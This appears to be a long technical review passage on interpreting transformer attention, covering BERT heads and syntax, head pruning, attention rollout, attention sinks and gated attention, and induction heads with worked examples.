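Dependency grammar links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, its governor. In "the cat chased a mouse", "mouse" depends on "chased" as its direct object, and "a" depends on "mouse" as its determiner. Clark and colleagues treated each head as a guesser of such links:

1. They converted the attention pattern from tokens to words, because BERT splits about 8 percent of words into pieces. They added up the weights that a word's pieces received and averaged the weights that its pieces gave out.
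2. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's guess, ignoring the special markers.
3. They checked the guesses against the grammatical annotation of a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles, one relation at a time. They scored each head in both directions, from dependent to governor and the reverse.
4. As a baseline, they always guessed the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, and used whichever distance worked best for that relation.

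| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle ("up" in "give up") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary ("was" in "was sold") | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
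| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

A head's gain over its baseline is more informative here than its accuracy. The most accurate head, for verb particles, gains less than eight points over always guessing the previous word, while the direct-object head scores 87 percent against a baseline of 40. The gain is modest for subjects and practically zero for nouns that modify nouns. Each figure is for the best of 144 heads, which favours lucky ones, but luck would hardly explain the direct-object gain on a corpus of this size.

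A single head can also be the best for several relations. Head 4-10 was the best for four, including adjectives and both kinds of auxiliary verb. Head 8-10's score for direct objects covers only words that are direct objects, so it doesn't measure what the head does elsewhere. At words other than nouns, the head mostly attended to the separators.

Some of the readable heads tracked things other than grammar. Four heads put, on average, more than half their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word received more than about 10 percent. Head 5-4 linked mentions of the same person or thing, picking a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time. A rule that looks for a matching main word was correct 52 percent of the time, and a more elaborate set of rules was correct 69 percent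 of the time.

To estimate how much grammar the heads capture together, Clark and colleagues trained a small parser on their attention patterns, leaving BERT itself unchanged. A weighted sum of the heads' attention identified the right governor for 61 percent of words. The figure rose to 77 percent when the parser could also use the two words to decide how much weight to give each head. A network given the words and the distance between them, but no attention, reached 58 percent. Attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights gave only 30 percent, so the grammar came from BERT's training, not only the parser's.

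In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang, Bordia and colleagues (2019) independently found a similar result: some heads tracked single relations, but none parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline. Further training on grammaticality judgements or logical inference did not change this substantially. They concluded, more pessimistically, that reading attention weights directly may reveal little of what BERT-style models know about syntax. The two conclusions are compatible, since Clark and colleagues reached 77 percent only by training a second model to combine the heads.

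None of this shows that BERT uses the links. Clark and colleagues acknowledged this in their reply to Jain and Wallace. They wanted to know what the model had learned, and they counted a head that has learned a grammatical relation as a finding even if a given prediction doesn't depend on it. That aim is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than reading attention weights as information flow requires.

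### Removing heads

Two other studies in 2019 removed heads to find out which ones a model needs. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models. Most of their work concerned the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, which had 48 heads and, like BERT, no mask. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with an added penalty:

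penalty = λ × (sum over heads of the probability that the gate is not zero)

A larger λ closes more gates. In practice, each gate ended up almost fully open or fully closed, so closing a gate effectively removes its head. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder, the half of the model that generates the translation, fixed during this training so that it could not compensate for the removed heads.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. They estimated how sensitive a model's loss was to each head, then set heads to zero, starting with those that the loss was least sensitive to. They used a larger translation model and a BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

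| Study | Model | Heads removed | Retraining | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | English to Russian, mixed web and news text | 38 of 48 in the encoder | Yes | 0.15 BLEU |
| Voita and colleagues | English to Russian, film subtitles | 44 of 48 in the encoder | Yes | 0.25 BLEU |
| Michel and colleagues | English to French | About 20% | No | Not noticeable |
| Michel and colleagues | BERT, sentence inference | About 40% | No | Not noticeable |

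BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation, and these models scored around 30, so the losses are tiny. The large difference between the two studies comes at least partly from retraining. Voita and colleagues measured how many heads a translation encoder needs after retraining, while Michel and colleagues measured how many a trained model could lose without it. Their model's performance fell sharply when they removed more heads than the table shows.

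Their experiments also show why removing heads one at a time can mislead. Of the 96 heads in the translation encoder, only eight changed the BLEU score significantly when removed alone, and four of those improved it. In BERT, they could cut any single layer down to its best head without a significant loss of accuracy, but they could not do this to all the layers at once.

In the translation encoder, the readable heads were largely the important ones. Voita and colleagues defined three roles. A positional head gives its largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90 percent of the time. A syntactic head identifies some grammatical relation with accuracy at least 10 percent higher than always choosing the best fixed distance. The third role, attending to the rarest words in the sentence, belonged to a single head in the first layer. Pruning removed the positional and syntactic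 heads last, and when only 17 heads remained, every role still had at least one.

Two things weaken this result. Voita and colleagues identified the roles by inspecting attention patterns, focusing on heads that another measure had already ranked as important, so they were less likely to notice a readable role among unimportant heads. Roles also changed during the retraining. Some positional heads began to track grammar as other heads were removed, so a surviving head did not always keep its original role.

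These studies did not establish whether the BERT heads with readable roles are also the important ones. Michel and colleagues did not identify what their heads did, Voita and colleagues did not test BERT, and neither study removed head 8-10 to check whether BERT could still identify direct objects. Clark and colleagues suggested that many of the heads they could not interpret may have little to explain, because those heads hardly affect performance. That may be right, but the evidence linking readable roles to importance came from a different model.

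### From positions back to words

Even an important head only links positions. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT's last layer, a word typically supplies about a tenth of the content at its own position. This only slightly weakens the result for direct objects, which was about which position the head picks out, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which input words led to a classification. Brunner and colleagues named the BERT study among those whose conclusions may need another look for this reason.

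Abnar and Zuidema trained a small model to predict verb number. Its attention weights distinguished between positions in the first couple of layers but were almost uniform above the third. In those higher layers, every position may have held similar information, so it would have mattered less where a head read from. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace the weights back through all the layers to the input.

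The first, attention rollout, works as follows:

1. Average the attention patterns of all heads in a layer to get one table, A.
2. Account for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector past the attention layer. Add the identity matrix I, which has 1 for each position's link to itself and 0 elsewhere, and halve the sum so that every row still adds up to 1: Â = 0.5A + 0.5I.
3. Multiply the adjusted tables of all the layers, with the highest layer on the left: R = Â_L … Â_2 Â_1.

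Each entry of R sums the weights of all paths from an input token to a position at the top, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. The example below uses an invented two-layer model and the input "birds sing loudly". Each cell gives the weights on "birds", "sing" and "loudly", in that order.

| Position | Layer 1, A | Layer 1, Â | Layer 2, A | Layer 2, Â | Rollout, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
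| birds | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.61, 0.255, 0.135 |
| sing | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.38, 0.455, 0.165 |
| loudly | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.4, 0.55 | 0.255, 0.39, 0.355 |

In the second layer, the position of "loudly" gives only 0.1 of its attention to the position of "birds". But it gives 0.8 to "sing", which had itself drawn heavily on "birds" in the first layer. Three paths lead from the input "birds" to the final "loudly":

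- through the position of "birds": 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04
- through the position of "sing": 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- through the position of "loudly": 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055

They add up to 0.255, two and a half times the raw weight.

The identity term changes the answer a lot. If we leave it out and multiply the raw tables, we attribute 0.72 of the final "loudly" to "birds" and only 0.12 to "loudly" itself.

Attention flow uses the same adjusted tables but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the most that could flow between it and the chosen position at the top. A path carries no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity. In the example, the flow between "birds" and the final "loudly" is 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.55, and the flows for "sing" and "loudly" are 0.75 and 0.65. These scores don't add up to 1 because the algorithm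 computes each token's flow separately, with the whole network's capacity available each time. Attention flow also takes much more computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout has most of the same problems as the attention weights it multiplies. It averages the heads, so a head that tracks direct objects counts as much as one that does nothing useful. (Abnar and Zuidema also describe a version that traces a single head, but it still averages the heads in all the layers below.) Rollout ignores the value vectors, so it misses differences in their length and any cancelling between them, and it also leaves out the MLPs.

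The equal split between attention and the residual stream is another assumption. Abnar and Zuidema derived it by writing a layer's output as its input vectors plus an attention-weighted mixture of them. In a real layer, each head's OV circuit first transforms that mixture and can shrink it, enlarge it or change its direction. The true balance therefore varies between layers and positions, and the example shows that it can greatly affect the result.

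Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods with gradients and with blank-out, a test in which they replaced each input token with a blank. The table gives average rank correlations for attention from the classification marker.

| Model and comparison | Layer | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, blank-out | First | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Verb number, blank-out | Last | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
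| Verb number, gradients | Last | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Film-review sentiment, gradients | Last | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

In the last layer of the verb model, rollout and flow were far better than raw weights at predicting the effect of blanking out a word. However, the raw weights of the first layer did almost as well, and they need no algorithm. For the sentiment model, DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT), all three methods were close to useless by the gradient measure. It is hard to put much trust in a method that works on a small model trained for one task but barely beats raw weights on a pretrained one. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because they had made many simplifications.

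They also warned that both methods would favour the first tokens in a left-to-right model, where every position can attend to early tokens and few can attend to late ones. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and tested whether it could find the relevant words in a question-answering dataset. Rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for *AtMan*'s own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. Rollout was not designed for this use, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but the gap is very wide. Attention flow required too much computation to test on large models.

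Rollout remains in use, particularly for image models, and researchers have extended it to recurrent models. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes a further limit, which is that rollout produces the same map for every possible output, so a map for "defective" would be identical to a map for "sound". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) rightly uses "information flow" to mean what the rollout calculation encodes, not what actually happens to the model's internal vectors.

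### How researchers regard head-reading now

Interest has moved away from BERT. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) left it out of their survey, *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, and called many of the early conclusions about its heads outdated. They concentrated on left-to-right models, where researchers still name heads after their apparent functions.

The standard of evidence for such names has risen. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) distinguishes four findings that researchers often conflate: that removing a head damages a behaviour, that its output contains information about the task, that restoring its output repairs the damage, and that moving its output into another prompt transfers the function. Clark and colleagues' accuracy scores do not establish any of the four.

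In one of Quirke's cases, a head in the language model Qwen2.5-7B passed the first three tests on sums with clock times. Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, as expected if the head carried the instruction to add. But it rose by 1.34 in a control that copied from a prompt with the same operation, so the head was carrying general context and not the instruction. No head Quirke tested passed all four tests, although the full transfer test covered only about half of the combinations of model and task.

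A deeper objection is that the head may be the wrong unit to study. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many organisations, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) judge that interpreting single heads has been no more successful than interpreting single neurons, because both tend to serve several unrelated functions. They add that studying attention patterns "can often be misleading". This second claim rests on weaker evidence than the first, because the researchers they cite for it, Jain and Wallace and Pruthi and colleagues, worked mostly with LSTM classifiers.

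*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) cites an attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads that failed for more than 90 percent of them. The paper also describes a trained replacement for attention layers that splits them into smaller units, about a quarter of which were spread over several of the original heads. Some functions do seem to sit mostly within a single head. The standard example is induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. It is still not known why training keeps those functions together and scatters others.

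## Large weights on separators and first tokens

Clark and colleagues left out BERT's special markers when they matched its heads to grammatical relations, but those markers received much of the attention. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators. Most inputs were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, so the separators would have received less than 2 percent if attention had been spread evenly. Early heads attended heavily to the classification marker, and heads in the last layers attended heavily to full stops and commas.

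Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to a separator in BERT is a "no-op", which lets a head do nothing when its function doesn't apply. Large weights on separators would then not show where information travels. The direct-object head fits this idea, since words that can't be objects attend mostly to separators in that head. Clark and colleagues doubted that separators hold a summary of each passage for other heads to read, because the separators would first have to gather that summary from the passage, and more than 90 percent of the attention from a separator's position goes to the separators themselves.

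To test the idea, they calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's error at filling in hidden words. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to the separators becomes heavy, small changes in that attention would make very little difference to the error.

### Correcting weights for vector length

Kobayashi and colleagues found out why by applying their measure of weight times vector length to BERT. For position j it is

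A_ij ‖f(x_j)‖, where f(x) = W_O (W_V x + b_V)

and b_V is a learned constant that BERT adds to every value vector.

On the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used, the markers and punctuation again had remarkably large weights but generally contributed little, because larger weights tended to fall on shorter vectors. This tendency was strongest for the separators, where the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification marker, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the no-op hypothesis, since a head that attends heavily to a separator gets little from it.

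Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. Attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). Common words therefore have less influence in BERT mainly because of the OV circuit, which an attention plot doesn't show.

The correction makes attention somewhat more useful for aligning words in a translation. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to work out which German word each English word translates. In the best layer, choosing the word with the largest weight gave an alignment error rate of 29.8 percent, and choosing the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0 percent. Part of the improvement came from discounting the end-of-sentence marker, which often had a large weight but a short vector.

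### What happens when the first token is dropped

Language models that predict text from left to right also put large attention weights on particular tokens, usually the first. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across this pattern while trying to run chatbots on endless text. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits the store's size, but the models failed as soon as the first few tokens were dropped.

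The table shows the effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The total number of stored tokens is the same across each row.

| Model | Recent tokens only | First token also kept | First four also kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
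| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

The meaning of the first tokens hardly mattered. In a separate test on Llama-2-13B, perplexity was 5,158 when only recent tokens were kept and 5.40 when the first four were kept as well. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those four with line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60. They called such tokens attention sinks because they attract large weights regardless of their meaning.

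*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common sinks are. It counted a head as having a sink if the head gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average over texts of 64 tokens. By this standard, 99 percent of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink, as did 77 percent in GPT2-XL. In LLaMA3-8B, the figure was still 91 percent when the input was a random string of tokens. Sinks appeared even in a model with 14 million parameters.

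### How softmax produces a sink

Xiao and colleagues attributed the attention sink to softmax, which forces a head's weights to sum to 1. For example, a hypothetical head that responds to apostrophes must still distribute a total weight of 1 when the only available positions are a start-of-text marker and three ordinary words, none containing an apostrophe.

1. Suppose first that the marker is missing and the three words all score 0. Softmax gives each a weight of one third, so the head adds an average of three irrelevant values to the residual stream.
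2. Lowering the scores doesn't help. If all three words score −10, their weights are still one third, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.
3. Now add the marker, with a score of 5. Its weight is 0.98, and each word's weight is below 0.007.
4. If the marker's value vector is short, the head's output is now close to zero.
5. When an apostrophe does appear, it can outscore the marker. With a score of 10, it gets more than 0.99 of the attention.

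The same arithmetic explains the damage when the first token is removed from the key-value cache. Without the marker, each word's weight returns to one third, about fifty times what it was. The head then adds the words' values at full strength, although they had contributed almost nothing before, and the same happens in many other heads at once.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) examines a real head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the start-of-text marker. In their example, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

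Any position could in principle serve as the sink. Xiao and colleagues thought that training settles on the first position because every later position can attend to it. The first token doesn't need to be a start-of-text marker. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models without one, 65 percent of heads formed a sink on whatever token came first.

### A constant term and very large activations

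A sink that serves as a no-op should contribute almost nothing. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, proposed a slightly different role, in which the sink contributes a constant. They found that a few numbers in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 numbers at a given layer were unusually large, and the largest was roughly 10,000 times the median. These large values occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, which also attracted most of the attention in later layers.

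Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed these massive activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-13B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average over other texts left it at 4.88. Zero ablation and mean ablation give different results here because the model needs the massive activations to work but gets no information from them about the particular text.

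The researchers also split the attention output into the part from the sinks and the part from all other tokens. The sinks' part was nearly identical at every position and very similar across inputs, so it worked like a bias term, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a later check that found the same consistency in every head where sinks emerged.

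Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how massive activations help to create sinks in the Llama and Qwen families:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers transform its vector in the same fixed way in every text. This turns nearly any token in that position towards one particular direction.
2. An early MLP strongly amplifies that direction and adds huge values to a few entries of the vector.
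3. Before each later attention layer, normalisation rescales the vector to a standard length. The huge entries dominate, and almost everything specific to the token shrinks away.
4. The resulting key is nearly the same in every text, so a head can learn queries that match it reliably.
5. Near the end of the network, one or more late layers cancel the huge values by adding their opposites.

A result from Gu and colleagues fits this account. When they gave Llama and Mistral models one token repeated 64 times, the sinks disappeared. They proved that in such models every position then has the same vector, so every position has massive activations and the attention spreads across all of them.

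But massive activations are only one way to make a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models and measured the share of heads with a sink. Adding an extra normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but cut the share only from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each number separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the share to 61.0 percent.

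### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that training produces sinks in so many heads because sinks slow the mixing of vectors across positions. Attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more alike. In a deep model with a long text, they may become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink mixes the vectors very little.

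They supported the argument with an upper bound on how much the final vector at position j can change when the input at position i changes slightly:

sensitivity ≤ C^L × (sum over all paths from i to j of the product of the weights along the path)

Here L is the number of layers, and C is a constant that limits how much any layer can magnify a change. Each weight is summed over heads, with a term added for the residual stream. The products resemble those in attention rollout. A sink lowers the bound by taking weight away from the paths between other tokens. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change the weights.

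Three experimental results fit the theory. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the vectors at other positions much more when the start-of-text marker was missing. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with more than 0.8 of their attention on the marker rose with model size, from 46 percent at 8 billion parameters to 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion. In small models trained on the same total amount of text, sinks were almost absent when the training passages were 128 tokens long and much more common with longer passages.

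The Gemma experiment is the hardest to interpret, because removing the marker disrupts a model that has learned to rely on it. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with a marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The extra mixing may result from that disruption, and it doesn't show that training produced the sink to prevent mixing. Gu and colleagues compared five model families, using their lower threshold of 0.3, and found the trend with model size only in Pythia.

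The evidence on text length conflicts too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied which positions counted towards the training loss. When early positions counted, 42.1 percent of heads had a sink at a maximum text length of 256 tokens, and 46.0 percent did at 4,096. When only positions from 2,048 to 4,096 counted, the share was 1.2 percent. They concluded that sinks mainly help heads to concentrate on nearby tokens, by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. If long texts made sinks necessary, training only on late positions should have preserved them. This result weakens one of the main arguments for the brake but doesn't refute it, because the two studies used models of very different sizes and changed different things.

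The three accounts overlap, because a head that adds nothing, or the same constant everywhere, also mixes little information between tokens. Sinks therefore probably reduce mixing, whether or not that is why they emerge in training. The no-op account has the most direct support, because it predicts which architectural changes should make sinks disappear.

### Models without sinks

If heads use sinks because softmax gives them no other way to switch off, a head with its own switch shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this at Alibaba's Qwen team. They multiplied each head's weighted sum of values by a gate:

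gated sum = (Σ_j A_ij v_j) ⊙ σ(W_G x_i)

Here v_j is the value at position j, W_G is a learned matrix, σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The gate depends on x_i, the vector at the attending position, so it can let a head's output through at one token and nearly block it at the next. The models in the table have 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token.

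| Gate | Attention on first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| Separate value for each entry of each head | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 7.3 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1 | 5.801 |
| The same for every token | 36.4 | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1 | 5.900 |

The last three rows are strong evidence for the no-op account. The sink largely disappeared only when each head had its own gate and that gate depended on the current token and could close almost completely. A gate that could never fall below 0.5 left the sink nearly intact.

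Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a similar result in their 7-billion-parameter models. Gates that depended on the current vector cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0 percent to 4.5 percent when each entry had its own gate value, and to 6.4 percent when each head had a single value. Perplexity hardly changed.

The gate in Qiu and colleagues' models also adds a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices, which makes a head more expressive, so the lower perplexity doesn't show that sinks are harmful. Normalising each head's output, which adds a nonlinear step but no switch, lowered perplexity to 5.847 by itself. The gate helped most clearly on very long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended two smaller models to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ordinary one scored 31.7.

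A second approach is to train the model with a dedicated sink. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with a learned token at the start of every text. Keeping that token in the store was enough for a stable perplexity of 18.01, whereas an ordinary model needed at least two initial tokens to reach 18.05. But the model also depended more on its sink. Dropping it raised perplexity to 1,235, compared with 27.87 when the ordinary model lost its first tokens.

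The sink can also be a term inside softmax, with no token attached. One version, which the programmer Evan Miller proposed in 2023, adds 1 to the denominator:

A_ij = e^(s_ij) / (1 + Σ_k e^(s_ik))

where s_ij is the score before softmax. This is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros, and it allows all the visible weights to be close to zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 a learned key and value of its own. The model performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations. These designs mostly move the sink to a place where it can't be mistaken for a word.

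The third approach is to drop the requirement that weights sum to 1. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately, and found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

Some of these designs have moved beyond small experiments. Qiu and colleagues released their gated models in 2025 and described them as the first without attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) examines a newer hybrid of three linear attention layers, which carry a fixed-size running state, and one gated layer that can attend to the whole text.

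Sinks also matter less in masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in blanks over many steps and have no left-to-right attention mask. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the sinks in these models shift between steps and that masking the main ones does little harm.

### Reading a map that contains a sink

In a left-to-right model, a large attention weight on the first token can't carry information about later words, because the first token attends only to itself. This argument doesn't apply to a full stop in the middle of a text or to BERT's separators, because those positions can attend to other words.

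The weight on a sink can still be informative. If the sink contributes a constant vector, the amount of that vector in the head's output depends on how much attention went to other tokens. Later layers could in principle use this to detect whether the head found a match. Similarly, in the classifiers that Bai and colleagues trained, the choice of meaningless token indicated the review's class.

Deleting the sink from a plot and rescaling the remaining weights can be misleading. In the apostrophe example, this would give each of the three words a weight of one third and suggest that the head had averaged them, when it had done almost nothing. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, noted that many studies exclude the special tokens, and warned against drawing conclusions from the remaining pattern if attention to those tokens matters when the model runs.

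Multiplying weights by vector lengths avoids this mistake, but it measures only what a position adds to the output, not how much the position reduces the weights on others. The start-of-text marker scores near zero, even though removing it would make the other weights fifty times as large. A sink can therefore be essential to the model's predictions while supplying almost no content.

In an ablation, deleting the first token can ruin a model, but removing a head that nearly always attends to that token may do little harm. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes pruning such heads while keeping the token.

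Developers can also make a sink carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes SinkTrack, a method that injects information about the context into the sink while the model runs, without changing the model's parameters. In a model altered this way, large attention weights on the first token may reflect a flow of content from that token.

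## Induction heads: finding them and testing what they do

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) then proposed that induction heads might account for most of what language models of any size learn from their prompts.

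An induction head's attention pattern is among the easiest to read, and researchers know how it arises in small models. It is harder to establish how much a model depends on the heads that show this pattern, and the answers have changed since 2022.

### A circuit of two heads

Take the prompt "Marta Ruiz phoned, and Marta", and suppose that each name is a single token. The natural continuation is "Ruiz". In the model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, two heads in different layers produce this kind of prediction together:

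1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Ruiz", it reads the vector for "Marta" and adds a mark to the residual stream that encodes "the token before this one was Marta". It adds a corresponding mark at every other position.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Marta". This query encodes the current token.
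3. The induction head computes its keys from the marks. The key at "Ruiz" therefore encodes "Marta" and matches the query. The key at the first "Marta" encodes whatever came before it, so it doesn't match.
4. Softmax turns the match into a large attention weight on "Ruiz".
5. The head's OV circuit copies the identity of the attended token, which makes "Ruiz" more likely as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call the third step K-composition, because one head builds its keys from another head's output. Where the head attends does not depend on which token "Ruiz" is. If the prompt had begun with "Marta Singh", the head would have attended to "Singh" for the same reason, so the circuit works on sequences the model has never encountered. When nothing matches, the head uses the first token as an attention sink, as other heads do, and adds almost nothing.

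A single attention layer can't do this. The score between two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions, and in the first layer each vector contains only its own token and perhaps its position. The vector at "Ruiz" has no information about the word before it, so its score with the second "Marta" would be the same if that word were different.

One-layer models copy more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that, in one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the probability of tokens that had already appeared, where those tokens were plausible. Such a head works with fixed triples of tokens, for example raising the probability of "mind" after "in" if "keep" came earlier. Where the head reads is determined separately from what it promotes, so a head that promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

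Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the two-head account in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer models, he replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the damage with that from removing the head. Attending only to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 percent. Including matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10 percent. These rules therefore account for most of the induction head's contribution, but about a quarter comes from something else.

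### What the plot leaves out

A plot of the induction head's attention shows a strong line from the second "Marta" to "Ruiz". The line correctly shows where the head reads and, because the head copies what it reads, also gives a fair account of what reaches the prediction. But the head attends to "Ruiz" because that token follows the first "Marta", which may receive almost no weight from this head.

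The plot of the previous-token head is more misleading. The head attends one position back everywhere, which looks like a simple positional pattern, and the plot doesn't show that a later head depends on its output. Elhage and colleagues warned that anyone who missed this dependence would completely misunderstand the previous-token head.

Gradients and attention rollout also have trouble with this circuit. When an induction head gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in the key hardly changes the weight. A gradient may therefore assign little importance to the first "Marta", even though the match depends on it. Attention rollout multiplies the patterns of successive layers, which makes sense when a later head passes on content that an earlier head delivered. In an induction circuit, the earlier head instead changes the later head's attention weights, which the product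 of the two patterns doesn't represent.

### Scoring heads on random tokens

On ordinary text, a head may attend to the right token only because it is a common continuation. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where normal word statistics are no help. An induction head must have two properties:

- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
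- **Copying:** the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to.

Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit. The usual measure of prefix matching, also called the induction score, is an average of attention weights. For a sequence of n random tokens that appears twice,

induction score = (1/n) × Σ A(i′ → i + 1)

where i′ is the second occurrence of the i-th token, and i + 1 is the position just after its first occurrence. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used 50 random tokens and averaged the score over 1,000 such sequences.

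The table shows invented attention weights for three heads on the input "fig cord nine moss fig cord nine moss". Each weight is the attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. Numbers in brackets are positions.

| Token in the second copy | Token that followed it before | Induction head | Head that attends to the earlier copy of the same token | Head that attends evenly |
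|---|---|---|---|---|
| fig (5) | cord (2) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| cord (6) | nine (3) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| nine (7) | moss (4) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| moss (8) | fig (5) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| **Score** | | **0.75** | **0.05** | **0.16** |

The second head also detects the repetition, but it scores low because it attends one position too early. The third head scores 0.16 only because the sequence is so short. If the repeated block were 50 tokens long, uniform attention would score about 0.014.

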